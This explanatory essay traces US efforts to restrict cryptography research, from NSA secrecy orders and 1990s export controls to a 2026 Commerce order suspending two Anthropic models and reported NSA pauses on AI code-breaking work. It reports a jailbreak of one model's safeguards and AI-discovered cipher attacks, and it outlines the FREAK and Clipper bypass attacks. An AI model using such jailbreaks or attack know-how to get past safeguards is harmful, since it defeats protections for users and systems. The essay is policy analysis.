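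Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, had more success talking to academics in person. At Berkeley he spent an hour with hostile faculty members in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf". Then the university's vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth, and to say what they would do about it. The discussion turned to possible compromises.

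In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He argued that the agency would not still be intercepting messages if it did not sometimes break foreign codes. He warned that unrestricted publication could help other countries fix the weaknesses in their codes, which would harm American defence and foreign policy as well as the agency. He proposed that the government leave most research alone and intervene only in the most difficult cases.

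The argument is sound, but Inman could not support it with examples, because naming a code the NSA had broken would have revealed the success he wanted to protect. His listeners had to trust him, and in the same speech he called the charge that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Given the agency's request for a shorter key, Corrigan-Gibbs judges his denials misleading, if not incorrect.

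The dispute over grants resumed in 1980. Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He warned that openly publishing their results could seriously harm national security, and suggested that the NSA support the work instead. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify his results. According to the National Research Council, the NSA also offered to take over the funding of all unclassified cryptography, which would have let it subject every proposal to secrecy review. The White House decided that the NSF and the NSA would both continue to fund the field.

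Adleman got his NSF grant in December 1980, on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while the government examined them. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. It negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The NSA set up its own unclassified grants programme, and Hellman was one of the first applicants.

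### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group at the suggestion of the NSF's director. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Davida and Hellman took part. The group considered compulsory review of cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because members, who had neither sought nor received security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

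Instead they recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author could still publish after losing the appeal.

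Hellman had come to accept that the agency had a legitimate concern and voted for the plan. Davida cast the only vote against it. In a minority report he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

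By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found national security implications in two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. This suggests that at most two papers were changed. The NSA's history also describes very few requests for changes, most of them easy to make, and mentions that the agency helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir.

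These figures suggest that the review was a light burden, but they also show that it did little for security. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published despite the review. Journals considered manuscripts while the NSA was reviewing them, and the researchers most determined to publish did not have to submit theirs to the agency.

Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true. Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect, with no apparent lasting chilling effect on research. Perhaps the NSA never withdrew its invitation, but researchers stopped accepting it.

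Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood their work and seldom objected to it. Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academies panel that was examining whether open science in general was giving away American technology to the Soviet Union. In its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the panel found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. It warned that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology, and security with it. The panel accepted limited controls in a few grey areas, such as fast-moving work with direct military uses that the Soviet Union could not obtain elsewhere.

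### The physicists' silence on fission

Physicists had tried voluntary restraint a generation earlier. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish findings that might lead to an atomic bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort failed. In 1940, with Europe at war, the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee, and journal editors sent it papers on uranium fission. Authors agreed to delay the sensitive ones, and some appeared only after the war.

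Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and they kept the measurement secret. Their secrecy may have had a large benefit. German physicists got a worse result, probably because their graphite contained impurities, and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project.

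The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov learned from the same silence. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin in April. The letter's influence is uncertain because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research.

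Flerov learned that the subject mattered without learning any of the results. Halting all publication in cryptography would have carried the same risk, because the field was small and a foreign agency could easily have noticed if Hellman and Rivest had stopped publishing. Occasional deletions from papers that still appeared would have been much harder to detect.

The physicists' restraint was also easier to justify. They chose it themselves in wartime, and the reviewers were fellow scientists with no interception programme to protect. The public did not need the withheld results for its safety, whereas banks and businesses needed good ciphers.

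### Britain's earlier discovery

Britain's interception agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key encryption before the Americans who published it. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks devised what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a version of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on keys soon afterwards. GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997.

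The NSA knew about GCHQ's work. The agency's history, which does not name GCHQ, says that people within "the cryptologic community" had discovered the RSA technique five years earlier and still regarded it as secret. GCHQ kept the secret for more than two decades, but others still had the same idea. Diffie and Hellman published about six years after Ellis's paper, and RSA came less than four years after Cocks's. The necessary mathematics was in textbooks, and the growth of computer networks gave researchers a reason to apply it.

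Rivest's grant proposal is even stronger evidence against relying on review. The NSA's reviewers did not recognise that his project might lead to a result the agency already had in its files. Reviewers would find it harder to anticipate a discovery that nobody has yet made.

Secrecy does sometimes delay outside discovery for longer, as it did with differential cryptanalysis. Fewer outsiders were looking for that attack, and IBM had agreed to keep it secret. But the delay helped the public mainly because DES already resisted the attack.

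### The five questions applied

The published ciphers threatened the NSA's interception work rather than the people who used them. Inman's later assessment weakens the case for restriction. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he expected and that the consequences were less dramatic than he had feared. This is his recollection, and the intelligence that could confirm it is mostly secret, but he had good reason to remember the danger as serious.

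The NSA had a stake in the secrecy orders and also decided on them. When its directorates disagreed over the scrambler, its director sided with the one responsible for interception. The review scheme was much fairer, because the NSA's appointees were a minority on the appeal committee and authors could ignore the result. The researchers had personal motives too. Hellman later admitted that he had followed his ego during the dispute, believing that he would never have more influence on society. He came to reject that way of deciding after watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working after Germany's defeat.

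Others would have made the main discovery anyway, since the British already had. The research that the NSA wanted to slow was itself defensive, so restricting it would have delayed protection for companies and private citizens. Inman came to agree. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would instead have wanted to know how quickly researchers could supply systems to protect commercial as well as government information. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm caused by weak security outside government.

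The formal restrictions ended quickly or faded away. The two orders lasted months, Congress never took up the proposed law, and the review scheme lapsed or became irrelevant. The NSA's influence over grants and technical standards had no comparable end date. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the agency turned to both once it saw that suppressing papers had little public support. Funding agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so outsiders can't easily tell how much research the NSA prevented that way.

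## Export controls on encryption, and on an AI model in 2026

The NSA's review scheme of the 1980s bound only researchers who agreed to it. The government had more power over encryption products and software through export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. For most of the 1990s these controls kept strong American encryption from most foreign buyers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the successors to these controls against two AI models.

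### Encryption as a munition

American export controls began in the First World War and became a peacetime system after the Second. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the executive branch decide which products and technical data needed a licence. It also exempted most of those decisions from public comment and judicial review, according to the National Research Council.

By the 1990s, the Commerce Department had a list of controlled civilian goods, and the State Department's Munitions List covered items "inherently military in character". Encryption appeared on both, because armies and diplomats had long been its main users, but most products with keys longer than 40 bits fell under the stricter Munitions List. The NSA, which read foreign messages, had a strong advisory role in both departments' decisions about which encryption products could be exported.

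The government openly justified the controls with the NSA's old reason, that better ciphers would make foreign messages harder to read. A State Department official also mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers, in a statement quoted in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a ruling on the controls by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit.

Besides shipments abroad, "export" included releasing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States, even by talking about it or letting the person look at it, which lawyers call a deemed export. Posting encryption software on a website also counted, unless the owner took precautions to keep foreigners out. Officials had also applied the rules on technical data to papers at open scientific meetings within the country, since foreigners might be in the audience.

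The Commerce Department's 1996 rules let anyone export a book containing encryption code, but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. The department reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The rules exempted other kinds of software if they were publicly available, came out of fundamental research or were already on sale from foreign suppliers, but did not extend these exemptions to encryption.

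### Why 40 bits

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on quick export approval for mass-market products that used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. The table gives the time an attacker would need to try every key at a billion guesses a second. On average, an attacker would find the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
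| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

A million such machines working together would break a 56-bit key in just over a minute, but a 128-bit key would take them about 10¹⁶ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

A billion guesses a second was beyond most attackers in the early 1990s, though presumably not beyond the NSA. But within a few years, researchers without the NSA's resources were finding keys by guessing. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

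A limit on key length weakens a product against every attacker, not only the NSA. In 1996 the software company Lotus negotiated an exception for the foreign edition of Notes, its email and document program. This edition used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could recover them. The exception gave foreign customers better protection against thieves without improving their protection against the United States, because the NSA had only 2⁴⁰ keys to try, while anyone else had 2⁶⁴, nearly 17 million times as many.

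### The Clipper chip

The government wanted a similar arrangement for telephones within the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. The White House responded in April 1993 with a plan for a chip called Clipper, partly to prevent a mass market in telephones that the police could not tap. The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, and the government would keep the ability to decrypt calls.

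Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and the call's key, which was locked with the permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could use the serial number to obtain the two halves, unlock the call's key and listen. The receiving chip checked a 16-bit checksum in the block and would not work if the checksum was wrong, so that users could not leave the block out.

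Almost all the written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted it anyway as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and AT&T put Clipper into its telephone.

A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed how to get round the check. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so about one random block in 65,536 will pass. A user could generate random blocks and test them until one was accepted, which took less than an hour on average with Blaze's equipment. The user could then communicate with full-strength Skipjack, and investigators would find only a meaningless block. The delay made the method awkward for telephone calls, but it was practical for email.

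Blaze's attack defeated the government's access to messages without compromising their confidentiality. A self-protective restriction would forbid this sort of research, but the NSA had supplied the cards that Blaze tested and did not stop him from publishing. The public therefore learned, before the government had spent much more on the scheme, that determined criminals could evade it, and few people bought Clipper telephones.

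Officials then used export licences to promote the same idea. In 1995 they proposed easier licensing for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an authorised third party could obtain the keys.

### Four challenges to the rules

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on it. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which could leave the country legally. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the software from it.

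Phil Karn, an engineer, tested the distinction between books and disks. In 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said the book was free to export, but it classed a floppy disk with a verbatim copy of the code as a "defense article". Karn sued. A district judge ruled against him in 1996, an appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed, and further changes in 2000 made the dispute moot.

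Daniel Bernstein got furthest in challenging the rules. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that they controlled ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program under four printed pages long, to show that anyone could turn such a function into a cipher. When he asked the State Department if he could publish it, officials told him he needed a licence for the program, for a set of instructions in English and for his academic paper. They dropped the claim about the paper only after he sued in 1995.

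The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, because source code can be used to run a computer. Judge Marilyn Patel of the district court held in 1996 that source code was speech, and the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express methods precisely, much as economists use graphs. Judge Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics like Bernstein sometimes used code to explain ideas, but said that most people who downloaded encryption software wanted to run it. He thought Bernstein could challenge how officials had applied the rules to him, but could not have them struck down for everyone.

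The dissent has a point about ordinary users, but it does not meet the majority's objection to the procedure. The court measured the rules against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that licensed films. *Freedman* requires three safeguards when officials must approve speech in advance:

1. The restraint lasts only for a brief, specified time.
2. A court can review it promptly.
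3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove that suppression is justified.

The encryption rules failed on all three counts. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, which promised an answer only "within a reasonable time". The regulations ruled out judicial review of the final decision, and the government never had to go to court. Officials also had almost unlimited discretion, since the test was whether an export was "consistent" with national security and foreign policy.

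In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Judge Patel held that he no longer had standing to sue.

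The case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, set a firmer precedent. He taught a course on computers and the law and worried that the rules might keep foreign students out of his class. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for an electronic copy. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. It did not decide whether those rules were constitutional.

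### Relaxation, and what the controls achieved

At Congress's request, the National Research Council examined the whole policy, and in 1996 it recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to become easy to export immediately. Most of its committee had received classified briefings, yet the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without secret information. This undercut the claim that outsiders could not judge the NSA's case.

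At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones for banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and let people publish freely available source code without a licence.

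The intelligence benefits of the controls are mostly secret. The controls probably helped, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for several years American software sold abroad came with weak encryption. A careful adversary could avoid it by using PGP or buying a foreign product. So the controls would have worked best against careless targets, who can still be valuable.

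The harms are easier to see. American companies had to maintain a separate, weaker version for foreign customers or sell everyone the weak one, while foreign competitors had no such limit. Any thief with enough computers could break the weak version's 40-bit key, which left foreign customers exposed. The controls also discouraged criticism. The council's report, as the Ninth Circuit quoted it, described companies that felt "at the mercy of the export control regulators" and so had reason to keep their complaints private.

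### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the damage came to light 15 years after the rules had gone. In the 1990s American web servers had to communicate with foreign browsers that supported only weak encryption, so engineers built "export" modes into the protocol that secures web connections. These modes limited RSA keys to 512 bits. RSA keys are longer than those of ordinary ciphers because an attacker factors them and does not have to guess them. Many servers still supported the export modes in 2015, when researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. It works as follows:

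1. A browser asks a server for a strong connection. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Factoring a 512-bit key took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they restarted, so factoring it once could expose many connections. When the researchers announced the attack in March 2015, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the export mode, including the one for the NSA's public website.

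Two months later another group disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on the export version of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on keys. This flaw was in the protocol itself. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

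These figures measure exposure, and no large-scale criminal use of either attack came to light. The developers and website operators who left obsolete modes switched on for 15 years share the blame, but the modes existed only because of the export rules. Many of the people at risk in 2015 were Americans, whom the controls had been meant to protect.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of an AI model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios'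 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

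The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, noted that the letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

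The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the most worrying result. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

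Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this assessment, and it chose to share the report with Moussouris. A researcher at Britain's AI safety institute gave some independent reason for concern when he said on the day of the release that his team was making "substantial progress" toward a much broader jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). But the government has not published the evidence behind its order, so outsiders can examine only one side's tests.

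The best defence of the order is that officials may have needed to act quickly. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, explains that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. An attack can do damage within hours, whereas a wrongly suspended model can be restored. That reasoning justifies a short emergency halt, but it offers less support for an order with no end date and no stated reason.

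The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a private "is informed" letter, and it had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face. But a user who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

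The shutdown hurt people who were using the models for defence. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also given the government commitments to look for and deal with security risks, to work with officials on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*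 (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### The order measured against *Freedman*

*Freedman* governs restraints on speech, and no court has decided whether access to an AI model counts as speech. The safeguards *Freedman* requires are still a useful measure of fair procedure, and the 2026 order had none of them.

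The restraint was brief only because the department chose to end it. The encryption rules had at least set a 90-day limit for the first decision, but Lutnick's letter set no limit and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The 2018 export statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later, before any ruling. The burden of proof also fell on the wrong party by *Freedman*'s standard, because Anthropic had to apply for a licence or satisfy officials without seeing their reasons in writing.

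Congress also got few answers. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked what evidence supported the order, what would end it, and whether the department had followed the consultation process the statute requires for new technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported.

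Courts can act quickly when the government asks them to. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar information, but it had to make its argument to a judge first. The Commerce Department could have used a comparable procedure in 2026, with a halt of a few days while a judge read the evidence in private.

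### The five questions applied

The encryption controls, like the restrictions of the 1970s, mainly protected the NSA's interception work. The 2026 order has a better justification, because a model that helps criminals break into computers could harm the public directly. The government was also concerned about its own systems. An administration official told Axios that models as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration to make sure the national security apparatus was "hardened enough".

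In both cases, the officials who decided had a stake in the outcome. The NSA advised on licences for products that would make its work harder. In 2026, the Commerce Department issued its order while another part of the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This does not show that the dispute caused the order, but an independent reviewer could have investigated whether it did. Two appeals courts did at least review the encryption rules, though this took years.

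Others could do much of what the controls were meant to prevent. Foreign programmers could write strong ciphers from published descriptions, and according to Anthropic's tests, other companies' models could already do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Those test results weaken the case for suspending Fable over this jailbreak, but they don't show that Mythos's full abilities were available elsewhere.

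The encryption controls hurt defensive work by making products weaker, and they gave the people who relied on those products nothing in return. The results in 2026 were mixed. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness within weeks, and the department restored Mythos to selected American defenders before restoring it to the general public. But those defenders had gone without it for two weeks, and foreign hospitals and companies waited longer.

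Neither restriction had an end date. The encryption controls lasted until commercial pressure, lawsuits and better computers made them hard to defend. The 2026 order ended much sooner, but the power used to issue it remains. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the President's voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The executive order that set up the scheme expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

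## The NSA and AI code-breaking research in 2026

The June order against Fable and Mythos relied on export law and a formal letter. Later in 2026, the NSA seems to have restricted AI companies just by asking. By December it had reportedly persuaded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop using AI to search for weaknesses in ciphers, and was considering rules for such work. Companies and agencies have publicly confirmed parts of this account, but most of what is known about the pauses and the proposed rules comes from anonymous sources.

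### The attacks Anthropic published in July

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found with little human help. One was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing electronic documents, meaning that it is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could quickly factor the numbers that protect RSA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that chose DES, runs public competitions to find replacements. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

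HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover a signer's key, an attacker must find a hidden way to line up two descriptions of the same grid. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the grid that leaves it unchanged, would make this easier, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, and the whole attack took about 60 hours to develop and verify. It reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they now need keys twice as long for the same security, which weakens HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so the attack put no one at risk.

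The second attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST adopted AES in 2001, and it is now the most widely used cipher of its type. The 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos attacked a seven-round version. Attacks of this kind store a huge table of intermediate results and then look for matches. Earlier attacks had to repeat part of the search for each of 256 possible values. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster overall. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 10¹⁵ years at a billion messages a second.

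Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing, and the researchers who supervised the work were not specialists in the field. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The shortage was therefore of people who could tell a real attack from a plausible mistake, and a rule limiting who may see such results would make that shortage worse.

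Anthropic had shown the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and given the US government advance copies of its findings. It also asked what researchers should do if a model broke a cipher already in use.

### The warnings of November and December

On 30 November Anthropic published another result from unreleased models, a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards that NIST had already adopted. It had shown the work privately to several cryptographers earlier that month. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a new body of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack would need more computation than known attacks. Existing systems were therefore no easier to break, but Anthropic wrote that the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this type.

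On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency did not name the companies or the affected algorithms.

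The lack of detail left people guessing. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he told people to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for public-key encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply. By the end of the week a US official was assuring reporters that "people don't need to hoard food", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

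Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

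### The reported pauses

The joint statement defended testing ciphers as a way to give defenders time, and cited Goldwasser's objection to slowing research. It did not mention a pause.

The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses in this work at OpenAI and Anthropic. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reported that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

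Reuters gave more detail on 6 December in a report that Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report's two unnamed sources described pauses at three companies.

| Company | When the work reportedly stopped | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | No reply to Reuters; joint statement silent on a pause |
| Google | November | No reply to Reuters |
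| OpenAI | Recently, according to reports from 30 November | Referred Reuters to the joint statement; its chief executive supports government control |

The accounts differ on how complete the pauses were. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all of them had. Anthropic published its lattice papers several weeks after its pause reportedly began. It may have finished that research earlier, or the pause may not have covered lattices. If the *Times* account is right, some work could have continued in a small team monitored by the NSA.

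VandeHei also said the agency was alarmed because the companies had told it that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They said they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei did not name his sources either.

Nobody has reported a legal order behind the pauses, but they may not have been fully voluntary. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models and occasionally delays their release, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to agree to a request. By contrast, cryptographers who disliked the NSA's review scheme in the 1980s could publish anyway.

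### The three proposals, and the companies' own limits

Reuters' sources said the NSA had shared three proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

The first would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its secrets, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. American companies employ many foreign researchers, who generally cannot get clearances. One of Reuters' sources said some could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it.

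A clearance rule would also give the government lasting influence over the field. Officials can withdraw clearances as well as grant them, and American courts have been reluctant to second-guess such decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. A cleared cryptographer who criticised the NSA's advice would risk losing the right to do the job, so researchers would have a reason to be cautious even if no official ever abused this power.

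The second proposal would limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have already moved in this direction by jointly announcing stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies did not say in their statement whether the NSA had asked for these safeguards.

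Such a filter could also hinder a bank's engineer who is checking whether a cipher is safe. Limiting it to "widely used" ciphers may leave researchers free to test proposals such as HAWK, which would preserve some of the benefit. But it would also most tightly restrict research on the ciphers whose failure would hurt the most people. Approving some outside cryptographers for access could reduce this problem, though someone would have to decide whom to approve.

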